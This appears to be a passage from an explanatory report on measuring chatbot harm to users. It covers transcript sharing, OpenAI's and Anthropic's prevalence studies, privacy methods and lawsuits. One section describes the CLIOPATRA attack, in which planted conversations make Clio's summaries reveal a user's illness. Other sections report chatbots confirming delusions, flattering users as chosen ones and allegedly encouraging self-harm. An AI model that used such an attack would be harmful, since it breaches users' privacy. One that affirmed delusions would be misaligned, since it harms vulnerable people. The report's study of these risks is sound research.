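Private conversations can also become public through shared links. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who created a shared link could choose to make the conversation discoverable by search engines. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that journalists found thousands of these conversations in Google's results. The conversations didn't directly name the users, but several included details that would help identify them.

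The option was voluntary and carried a warning, but many people seem to have misunderstood it. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) describes the exposure as accidental for a significant number of users. Some may only have wanted to send a chat to a friend. OpenAI withdrew the option within days of the coverage, called it a "short-lived experiment", and began working with search engines to remove the results.

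By then other people had made copies, and removing a page from Google doesn't delete those. Fortune (2025) reported an early count of more than 4,500 conversations, but 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* later described a much larger set that a researcher had downloaded, which included discussions of confidential contracts and troubled relationships. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reported a further collection on the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages.

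The problem returned in July 2026, when Claude conversations appeared in Google's results. Fortune (2026) notes that Claude's chats are private by default and that only those with a shared link were affected. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that Anthropic told journalists it doesn't give search engines a list of these links and that nobody can guess them. These safeguards do little to protect someone who sends a link to one relative, who then posts it in a support group.

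*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that search engines had indexed or web archives had saved. A program flagged private information in 8% of them. About half of those conversations contained details identifying the user, and 3% contained health information. We can't infer from the 8% how often private chats contain such material, because people had chosen to share these conversations.

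In longer conversations, 60% of the private disclosures came in the final quarter, so someone who checks only the first few pages before sharing a chat could miss most of them. For a claim of harm, sending an export of the chat directly to a trusted checker is safer than creating a share link. If a link already exists, the user should save the evidence and then delete the link, though copies may survive.

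### Six ways to share

A team can publish the transcripts themselves or give outsiders a more limited way to check its work:

| Method | What a sceptic can check | What a donor risks |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the text | Every quotation, label and alternative reading | Permanent exposure to anyone who recognises them |
| Publish paraphrased excerpts | Whether the events described support the conclusion, but not the exact words | Recognition by people who know the story |
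| Publish codes and counts only | The calculations, but not whether the labels fit the messages | Little, unless a count describes only one or two people |
| Publish synthetic transcripts | How software or a new model handles similar text, but not what happened to real users | Little, unless the text follows one person's life closely |
| Give controlled access | Nearly everything, under supervision | A leak, or a reader who happens to know them |
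| Send the analysis to the data | Whether a different calculation changes the result, but not what the messages say | Little, if someone checks the results before releasing them |

Publishing the text gives sceptics the most evidence to examine. The signed partial transcripts described earlier would let readers confirm that a quoted message was genuine, though masking a single name in the message would invalidate the proof. But nobody can undo publication if the donor later regrets it.

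Codes and counts are less objective than they look, because they depend on labels that outsiders can't check without the messages. In the Stanford study of harmed users, a model flagged messages as calling the user historically important, but human readers disagreed with the label on most of the flagged messages sampled. Someone who had only the model's labels could have repeated every calculation without discovering this disagreement.

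Small changes to published counts can also expose someone. Suppose a study reports that a chatbot encouraged 11 of 19 users to self-harm. If one user withdraws and the corrected count is 10 of 18, anyone who knows who withdrew can tell that the chatbot encouraged that person to self-harm. Rounding the counts helps. Differential privacy can restrict such disclosures further by setting a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result.

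Synthetic transcripts avoid quoting anyone, but they can still identify people. Models traced nearly half of the synthetic AgentDoxx interviews to the real people whose lives had supplied the details, so Wen and Li have kept the interviews private. A safer method combines facts from many donors and leaves out any detail that only one of them mentioned.

Synthetic text can also look realistic while misrepresenting what people disclose. Wang and colleagues compared their synthetic chats with transcripts of real counselling sessions. On average, a model could infer almost the same number of facts from each (9.03 and 9.11). But the synthetic chats revealed the severity of a person's depression more often than the real sessions did (86% of the time, compared with 27%) and the person's sex less often (25%, compared with 86%). Synthetic transcripts are useful for testing software and training staff,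 but they can't show how often a chatbot harms people. Publishers should also label them clearly. When Wen and Li asked people to tell synthetic interviews from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

Controlled access lets approved people analyse data under set conditions, usually on a system from which they can't download it. A stricter method keeps the transcripts with their holder. An outside researcher writes a program using made-up examples, and the holder inspects it, runs it on the real transcripts and returns the results. The researcher can test a new explanation, such as whether flattery increased only after midnight, without reading anyone's messages. But if the program treats a short story as a confession, nobody outside the original team may notice. An independent reader could check for such errors by examining a random sample under controlled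 access.

### The Five Safes

Statistical agencies have long had to let researchers study tax, health and census records without exposing the people in them. Many use a framework called the Five Safes, which Britain's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. It asks five questions about a proposed use of data, and they apply well to transcripts:

| Question | What it could mean for transcripts |
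|---|---|
| **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use? | Approve a study of replies to suicidal users; refuse an insurer looking for risky customers |
| **Safe people:** will the researchers follow the rules? | Require training, a signed agreement and an employer who will enforce it |
| **Safe settings:** does the system prevent misuse? | Block downloads, web searches and outside AI tools |
| **Safe data:** how much could the records reveal? | Remove account details and saved memories, and mask names |
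| **Safe outputs:** could the results identify someone? | Have a second person check every table and quotation before release |

"Safe" here is a matter of degree, and strong protection in one area can allow more detail in another. In a locked-down system, a psychiatrist could read the bookkeeper's exact message times alongside his hospital letter. If the team emailed her the file instead, it would first have to remove much of what she needed to judge the cause of his illness.

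The framework also helps identify gaps in existing arrangements. Researchers who receive Stanford's DelusionEval passages, for example, keep copies on their own systems, so Stanford has less control over where they use the passages and what they publish. Wen and Li plan a hosted service for AgentDoxx that would let researchers run tests without receiving the transcripts and would include safeguards against identities appearing in models' answers.

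Checking outputs is harder for conversations than for statistics. An agency can withhold any table cell that describes fewer than, say, ten people. That rule doesn't work for quotations because each one describes a single person, so a reviewer has to judge whether someone could recognise the quotation, and will sometimes be wrong.

Controlled access also gives power to whoever grants it. Approval can take months, and a freelance journalist may not have an employer who can sign the access agreement. If a chatbot company holds the transcripts, it could turn away its most persistent critics and cite privacy as the reason. An independent body should decide on applications, publish its reasons for refusals and hear appeals. A critic who can't qualify could send questions to an approved reader with no stake in the answer.

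### Choosing a method

The best way to share transcripts depends on what a sceptic most needs to check. A single study may need several methods, such as publishing counts for everyone and giving people who doubt the labels controlled access to the transcripts.

| Purpose | What to share | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the public about a dangerous reply | The chatbot's exact words, with the user's message generalised | The donor approves the final wording, and a second person compares it with the original |
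| Explain how one person's illness developed | Paraphrased excerpts with day numbers instead of dates | A clinician outside the team reads the full transcript in confidence |
| Report how often a behaviour occurred | Codes and counts, with the instructions used for labelling | Round small numbers, and check that corrections don't expose anyone |
| Let a critic check the labels | Controlled access to a random sample of messages | An independent body approves readers and checks what they publish |
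| Let a critic test another explanation | A way to run the critic's program on the protected data | Someone inspects both the program and its results |
| Help developers test software | Synthetic transcripts that combine many people's experiences | Test whether they lead back to a real person, and label them as synthetic |
| Release a complete transcript | The text, without details about other people | Publish only if the donor is well, understands that it is permanent, and would agree even under their own name |

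## Measuring harm in the logs that companies hold

Researchers with donated transcripts can count how many donors had a worrying conversation, but not how many users did. Surveys can estimate how many people use a chatbot, and web-traffic firms can estimate visits to its site, but these estimates don't distinguish conversations about stopping lithium from conversations about cooking. Only the provider can both count the people who used its chatbot last week and search what they wrote.

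Even the provider's denominator is imperfect. It usually counts accounts, so a person with two accounts appears twice and a couple who share one appear once. Conversations that users deleted may be missing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, leaves business customers out of its published usage studies and says in its summary of one study that it keeps consumer conversations only for a limited time.

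### What OpenAI counted

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October:

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% (possible signs) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
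| Emotional reliance | 0.15% (possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT) | 0.03% (possible heightened attachment) |

The rows can't be added together because one user may show several kinds of signs. The two suicide figures also have different definitions, since only the message figure includes implicit signs.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what distress looks like in a conversation and how ChatGPT should respond, had outside clinicians review them, and applied them to users' conversations. It didn't publish the number of conversations it searched, the dates they came from, or how often its detection system was wrong. It called the analysis initial and warned that small differences in method can considerably change results for conditions this rare, and that later figures might not be comparable.

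Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* multiplied the percentages by the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. That gave 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The columnist welcomed the disclosure and hoped for new data within six months to a year showing whether OpenAI's changes had reduced the problem.

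In February 2026 OpenAI described new ways of testing its models with simulated conversations, and in May OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported better scores on internal tests, but neither update gave a new estimate of how many users were in distress. By September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. If the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania each week hadn't changed, that would be about 700,000 people, but outsiders can't tell whether it had.

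A figure for the spring of 2025 would be just as useful. The October post gives no comparable number, so its figures can't be used to tell whether the overly flattering GPT-4o update made more people ill. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were at first looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and weren't yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress.

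### Signs of distress are not harm from a chatbot

OpenAI's figures include people whose messages suggest distress, whatever the cause. They would have included the bookkeeper in his fifth week whether ChatGPT had told him to ignore his sister or urged him to see a doctor. They would also include someone who had been suicidal for ten years before opening an account.

Many people are in distress for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The figure of 1.2 million suicidal users is therefore not a count of people whom ChatGPT made suicidal. The comparison doesn't make 0.15% reassuring, though, because the 12.6% covers any serious thoughts over a whole year, while the 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent typed into ChatGPT in one week.

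A weekly figure can't be converted into a yearly one. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly share would be 0.07% if they were the same people every week and 3.6% if they were different people each time. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing how many accounts flagged in one week are flagged again the next.

Measuring the chatbot's replies comes closer to measuring harm. OpenAI estimated that, in real conversations about mental health, its October model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% less often than the August version, but it didn't give the rate for either model. A 65% fall could take the share of bad replies from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of those 560,000 people had one such conversation a week, about 39,000 would still get a bad reply in the first case and about 2,000 in the second. What counts as a bad reply is also open to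 dispute, since the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Why rare conditions are hard to count

When a condition is rare, even an excellent detector can be wrong more often than it is right. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that a detector catches 99% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). These accuracy figures are invented, and generous. Among a million users, the detector would produce this:

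| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows signs | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Doesn't show signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,692 | 998,308 | 1,000,000 |

Only 693 of the 1,692 flags are right, or 41%. A company that simply reported the share of users flagged would announce 0.17%, more than twice the true figure. In general, where p is the true share of users with the condition:

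share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

A company that knows its detector's accuracy can work backwards:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, here 0.1%, and the formula gives a true share of 0.07%. But a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the rate were 0.15%, the same 1,692 flags would imply a true share of about 0.02%. To tell which answer is right, the company would have to measure its false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which would mean checking many thousands of ordinary conversations.

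OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, explaining that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It doesn't state whether 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged or a corrected estimate. If it is the raw share, the specificity must be at least about 99.93%, because otherwise false positives alone would have exceeded 0.07% of users.

Missed cases, by contrast, make the count too low. A detector may miss a man who calmly explains that he has found a code in the tax tables, because his messages resemble an accountant's. If the detector caught only half of the 700 people, a reviewer would have to check about 2,850 unflagged users to find one it had missed.

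Definitions can matter even more than accuracy. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection. The share about mental health was 0.21% under a narrow definition, which required a real person asking for help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as high, under a broad definition that accepted a passing mention.

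The broad figure also illustrates the base-rate problem. When McBain and colleagues compared the classifier with human readers on 370 conversations, it correctly classified 87% of those about mental health and 95% of the others. At that error rate, it would flag about 5% of a collection that contained no mental health conversations. Much of the 4.90% could therefore be false alarms, though a test on 370 conversations is too small to estimate the error rate precisely. McBain and colleagues recommend reporting three groups separately: crises, requests for clinical help, and broader emotional conversations. If every company did so, readers would at least know which kind of conversation each figure covered.

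### How Clio summarises conversations

Counting signs of distress requires a company to know what it is looking for. Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it has since renamed Anthropic Insights, partly to find patterns that nobody had thought to search for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process in which language models do the reading and staff see only summaries of groups:

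1. **Extract.** A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Ordinary software records simple facts such as the number of turns.
2. **Cluster.** Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are similar. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
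3. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
4. **Audit.** A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description could still identify a person, a small group of people or a particular organisation.

Clio then sorts the groups into broader categories that staff can browse. The first step might summarize the bookkeeper's fifth-week conversation as "user believes he has found a code in official documents", and Clio might then group it with those of several hundred people who want confirmation of a secret discovery. An analyst would see the group and its size, but not the individual bookkeeper.

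Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so cost is unlikely to explain why companies publish so few figures, at least about broad topics.

### The study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for conversations that could leave people less able to run their own lives, which they call disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed those where the risk was negligible, such as most coding. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk. Anthropic's summary gives the severe rates:

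| Potential for | What "severe" covers | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to Claude | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

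Some of the groups Clio described closely resemble the cases that reached journalists. In one group, Claude agreed with users that they were prophets, gods or chosen ones. In another, it treated technical glitches and coincidences at work as proof of organised persecution.

Sharma and colleagues' rate of one in 1,300 conversations, or 0.076%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed symptoms in a week, whatever ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead, whether or not the user was ill. Their "severe" category includes made-up information, so a conversation in which a healthy user received a fictitious medical study might count.

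The rating model agreed with human readers to within one level in more than 95% of test conversations. This standard is lenient because "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart, and the study's main finding depends on distinguishing them. Moderate potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated 5% of those as "severe", these errors would make up more than a quarter of the severe total. The first filter erred in the other direction, discarding about a tenth of the conversations that belonged in the study.

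The study measured the potential for harm because a conversation rarely shows what the user did next. Some conversations did contain clues, such as one in which a user returned to say he had sent the message Claude drafted and instantly regretted it. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a regretted action in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably minimums, since many people never go back to a chatbot to complain. That is a reasonable point about missed cases, but with rates this low, the estimates could still be too high if the model sometimes flagged regret where there was none.

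Each rating also covered only one conversation. Someone who opened a new chat every evening for seven weeks would appear as dozens of separate conversations, each perhaps only mildly worrying. Anthropic acknowledges that studying users across conversations could reveal patterns that its current safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges, may miss.

Companies have reason not to treat user satisfaction as evidence of safety, because users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to others. Approval was below average when users seemed to have taken an action they regretted, but those who had apparently acted on a false belief still rated their conversations favourably. Based on the same rated conversations, the problem appears to have grown between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of user who rates replies may also have changed.

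### Can a summary give someone away?

Clio hides individual conversations, but its safeguards depend on language models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests whether an attacker could defeat those safeguards by planting conversations. The attacker writes chats designed to be grouped with one person's real chat and to make the group's summary reveal something from that real chat.

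Researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, not Anthropic's live system. They hid invented medical conversations among 1,000 public ones and assumed that the attacker already knew each user's age, sex and one symptom. Guesses about the illness based on those facts alone were right 22% of the time. The attack identified the illness in up to 65% of the medical chats, with almost no wrong answers.

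The 65% comes from a copy of Clio built on Qwen models, but Anthropic didn't design Clio's instructions for those models. With Claude models, the most successful version of the attack reached 39%. The risk also fell as the collection grew. Among 100,000 conversations, an attacker who guessed only when confident recovered 2% of the illnesses from the Claude version, even knowing five symptoms. Anthropic's own studies are larger still. But a 2% rate would still expose some people's illnesses, and the main tests left out Clio's final audit only because Annamalai and colleagues had examined it separately and found that it missed major leaks.

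Annamalai and colleagues report that Anthropic responded promptly. It questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice, acknowledged the general risk, and listed defences it was exploring, including better filters and tighter limits on who can use the system. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that these defences will be enough without a formal guarantee.

### Differential privacy

The guarantee they have in mind is differential privacy, the limit on one person's influence over a published result. To define it exactly, take a set of records D, and a second set D′ that is identical except that one user is missing. A program M that publishes a result is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

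Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is close to 0, any result is almost equally likely with or without the person's data.

Suppose a company finds that its chatbot encouraged 11 users to harm themselves last week. If it publishes the exact count, anyone who already knows about ten of them and suspects that the last is their neighbour learns a great deal. The company can instead add or subtract a random amount, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, that amount is typically about 2, so the company might publish 9 or 14. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that the neighbour was among the 11 could become at most 62% sure, because e^0.5 is about 1.65 and 1.65 / (1.65 + 1) is 0.62.

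An error of 2 badly distorts a count of 11 but is negligible in a count of 560,000. Differential privacy therefore suits headline figures like OpenAI's much better than descriptions of a small group of unusual cases. It also has to protect people, not single conversations, so if one user can add 100 conversations to a count, the company needs either 100 times as much noise or a cap on how many it counts from each person. Each further release weakens the protection. After two counts with ε = 0.5, the suspicious neighbour could be up to 73% sure.

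Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply differential privacy to Clio, because Clio publishes written descriptions and there is no obvious way to add noise to a sentence. Annamalai and colleagues note that another system, URANIA, does offer a formal guarantee for chatbot conversations. It uses differentially private methods to select keywords from groups of conversations, and a language model writes the summary from those keywords. This kind of guarantee directly addresses the planted chats, which work by making a summary depend heavily on one person's conversation. But it does not improve accuracy, so if 59% of a detector's flags are wrong, adding noise to the total will not correct them.

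### Three outside teams and Anthropic's data

In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers put their own questions to real conversations. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run independent public studies on an AI company's usage data. The partners were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) sets out who did what:

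| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the partners | Anthropic, from groups it already knew and trusted |
| Writing the questions | Each outside team, with technical advice from Anthropic |
| Approving the questions | Anthropic's legal and privacy staff |
| Running the analysis | Anthropic, on its own servers and at its own expense |
| Reviewing the output | Anthropic staff, who read every group description |
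| Drawing conclusions | Each outside team, after Anthropic had checked its account of the methods and data |

Each team received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026, but did not see the conversations themselves. By contract, Anthropic could object only on grounds of user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, or details that would help people break its rules. The teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly where a description explained how users had got around safeguards, and told the researchers why. It has published the same output the researchers received.

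None of the three teams set out to measure psychological harm. The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, users gave Claude a task with real consequences. The Oxford team came closest to studying harm, finding that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

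Researchers who study harm this way need, above all, to word their questions carefully. If they ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them, so the question needs an option for "nothing notable". Claude also tends to describe minor behaviour in severe terms, such as calling agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic strongly recommends against using such groups to measure how often a behaviour occurs. It adds that Clio's published accuracy was for topics and doesn't apply to judgements about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions, which are the judgements a study of harm needs.

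Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a group. The teams practised on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic removed all the answers to one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the prompt was badly phrased. The researchers chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions, but they relied on Anthropic to tell them whether the answers were sound.

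Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results before publication. They had two weeks, the full set of group descriptions and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available. They couldn't identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to require larger groups and to make descriptions less likely to copy such phrases.

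Annamalai and colleagues argue that this audit doesn't rule out their attack, because the specialists worked only from the finished output. Anthropic considered planted conversations separately and judged them impractical, since an outsider wouldn't know what a study was about or when to plant them. A researcher on the study would know what it was about, though, and could tell a friend. The objection is fair, but no one has found such a leak so far.

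### What other partnerships let outsiders see

OpenAI's best-known collaboration on emotional harm was with the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI staff ran automatic classifiers over millions of ChatGPT conversations, while MIT ran a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 volunteers, so the university didn't need to read ordinary users' chats. The results, published in March 2025, included troubling findings about heavy users. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the study gave safety researchers the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed until reports of severe cases appeared months later.

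Grants pay for research without necessarily opening the logs. DelusionEval, for example, had funding from OpenAI but relied on donated transcripts.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An assessor can examine a model thoroughly without seeing any user conversations, so an agreement is not evidence that outsiders have checked figures like the 0.07% unless it expressly covers user logs.

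### Whether to rely on the companies

Company figures have several advantages. They cover people who would never donate a transcript or contact a journalist, and they describe the models people are using now. Companies can produce them without sharing the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have also voluntarily published unflattering results.

The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, accepts that company data is the best available but distrusts the way researchers now get access to it. It says that partnerships are short and that researchers need contacts inside the company to ask for one. They also have to trust that the data is complete, and may hesitate to publish a finding that could end their access. The group has a side in this dispute, since it advised the Raine family's lawyers, but Anthropic's account of its own pilot supports several of these points. Anthropic chose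 partners it already knew and found the work slow and expensive.

Companies also have a reason to keep quiet if their rivals do, because the first to publish a rate of harm looks worse than one that has never measured it. The Center for Humane Technology therefore proposes a shared system that would let researchers run the same query on several companies' data. The FDA's Sentinel system works in a similar way, sending questions to hospitals and insurers and receiving only the answers. The Center also wants researchers to be able to follow an anonymous user across many conversations, which neither OpenAI's weekly figures nor Anthropic's single-conversation ratings allow.

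Even if companies ask the same question, their results may not be comparable if each uses its own detector. Suppose that 0.07% of users at each of two companies show signs of psychosis, and both detectors catch 99% of them. If one detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and the other 0.15%, the first company will report 0.12% and the second 0.22%. The second chatbot would look nearly twice as dangerous. The companies would need to use the same detector, or test their own on a common set of examples and correct the results.

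Any company could make its figures much easier to check without releasing a conversation. It would need to publish:

- the exact definition, with the instructions given to the detector;
- the dates, the number of users and conversations, and whom it left out;
- the detector's sensitivity and specificity, with the number of examples behind each;
- how often the chatbot gave a harmful reply, as a share and not only as a percentage improvement;
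- the same measurement at regular intervals, with the old method run alongside the new one whenever the method changes.

The company could also publish a hash of its plan and its list of sampled conversations before the analysis begins. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that the company hadn't redrawn the sample to get a more favorable result.

These steps would expose careless work more reliably than dishonest work, so an outsider should also test the detector. With the company's agreement, an auditor could open 200 accounts and hold a scripted conversation in each, half showing signs of mania and half containing fiction, jokes or questions about a relative's illness. If the detector flagged 60 of the first hundred and 15 of the second, the auditor would know that it had missed 40 conversations and wrongly flagged 15, without reading any real user's messages. However, scripted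 mania may be easier to detect than real mania.

For the most important figures, someone independent has to read real conversations. Two clinicians could judge a random sample of flagged users on a locked-down system, with names removed. If they confirmed 41% of 400 flags, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. But strangers would have read the private conversations of 400 people, most of them flagged by mistake. A sample of 100 would widen the margin to about 10 points, which is still narrow enough to distinguish a detector that is right 41% of the time from one that is right 80%.

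## Getting records through courts and regulators

A company can refuse a researcher's request for its logs, but it can't lawfully ignore a court order. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In a case about chatbot harm, the plaintiff can use discovery to get records that an account export leaves out, such as safety flags, the exact model version, test results and staff emails about known problems. Regulators can demand some of the same records without suing.

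### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents found his ChatGPT conversations by searching his devices after he died in April 2025. Their lawyers at Edelson PC argue in the *First Amended Complaint* that the chatbot's role would otherwise have stayed hidden forever. The Center for Humane Technology argues more broadly that researchers shouldn't need a death and a lawsuit to learn how a relationship like his with a chatbot develops.

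The lawyers used the conversations to count:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flags with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flags with more than 90% confidence | 23 |

Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. That rise is the most informative of these figures because it shows a change that an attentive reader could have noticed at the time. The comparison of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide with Adam's 213 is less informative, because ChatGPT's replies were probably longer and a reply that names a suicide hotline counts as a mention.

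The complaint presents the flags as what OpenAI's systems recorded in real time, but the passage listing them doesn't explain how the lawyers got the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run the conversations through it. The resulting scores would show what the tool could detect, but not what OpenAI's systems flagged while Adam was alive. The last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although the complaint describes it as plain evidence of danger. Establishing which flags existed at the time and whether anyone saw them would require OpenAI's own logs.

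In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT didn't cause the death, that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it (Insurance Journal, 2025). The complaint also quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Both sides therefore accept that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, but they dispute whether it made that risk worse.

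Both sides' counts can be accurate. A chatbot could recommend a hotline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. A neutral reader would need to read every message in which Adam expressed suicidal thoughts and record ChatGPT's reply, including replies that offered both a hotline and dangerous help.

Such a reader would need the whole transcript. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. It cited the transcripts' sensitivity and filed them under seal, so the judge could read them but the public couldn't. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed. OpenAI was asking for more secrecy about Adam's conversations than his parents wanted.

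Suing also exposes a family's private life. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service, along with videos and eulogies. A defendant can argue that such material shows what else was happening in a person's life, which matters when judging what caused the harm, but this request also covered mourners who were not part of the lawsuit.

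The Raine case is now part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. Coordination lets the families share discovery instead of each seeking the same company records separately, though Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that one plaintiffs' lawyer opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, a year after the Raines sued. In December, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law would hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

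KQED also interviewed Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died. Habib said the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. A reader can use that count to find the relevant sessions, but would need to read the surrounding sentences to tell whether the chatbot was encouraging despair or explaining Aristotle's ideas.

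### When a relative has died

Other families have had to ask the company for chat records. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. She told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she hadn't been allowed to see his final messages, because the company claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

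Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits, one involving his estate and the other brought for his mother's, over a chatbot that allegedly confirmed his delusions. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had declined to give his mother's estate the full chat history. Her lawyers quoted from videos Soelberg had posted of his conversations, so they were relying on excerpts he had chosen, probably while deluded.

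Soelberg's estate has a stronger claim to own the chats than his mother's estate does, because it represents the account holder. Her estate still has a strong reason to see them, since they may help explain why she died.

Most U.S. states have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law on access to digital files after death that wasn't written with chatbots in mind. An executor can usually get the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person agreed to it, in a will or through an account setting. The rules for other digital files are looser. Few 16-year-olds have written a will, so access to their chatbot conversations depends largely on whether those conversations count as electronic communications.

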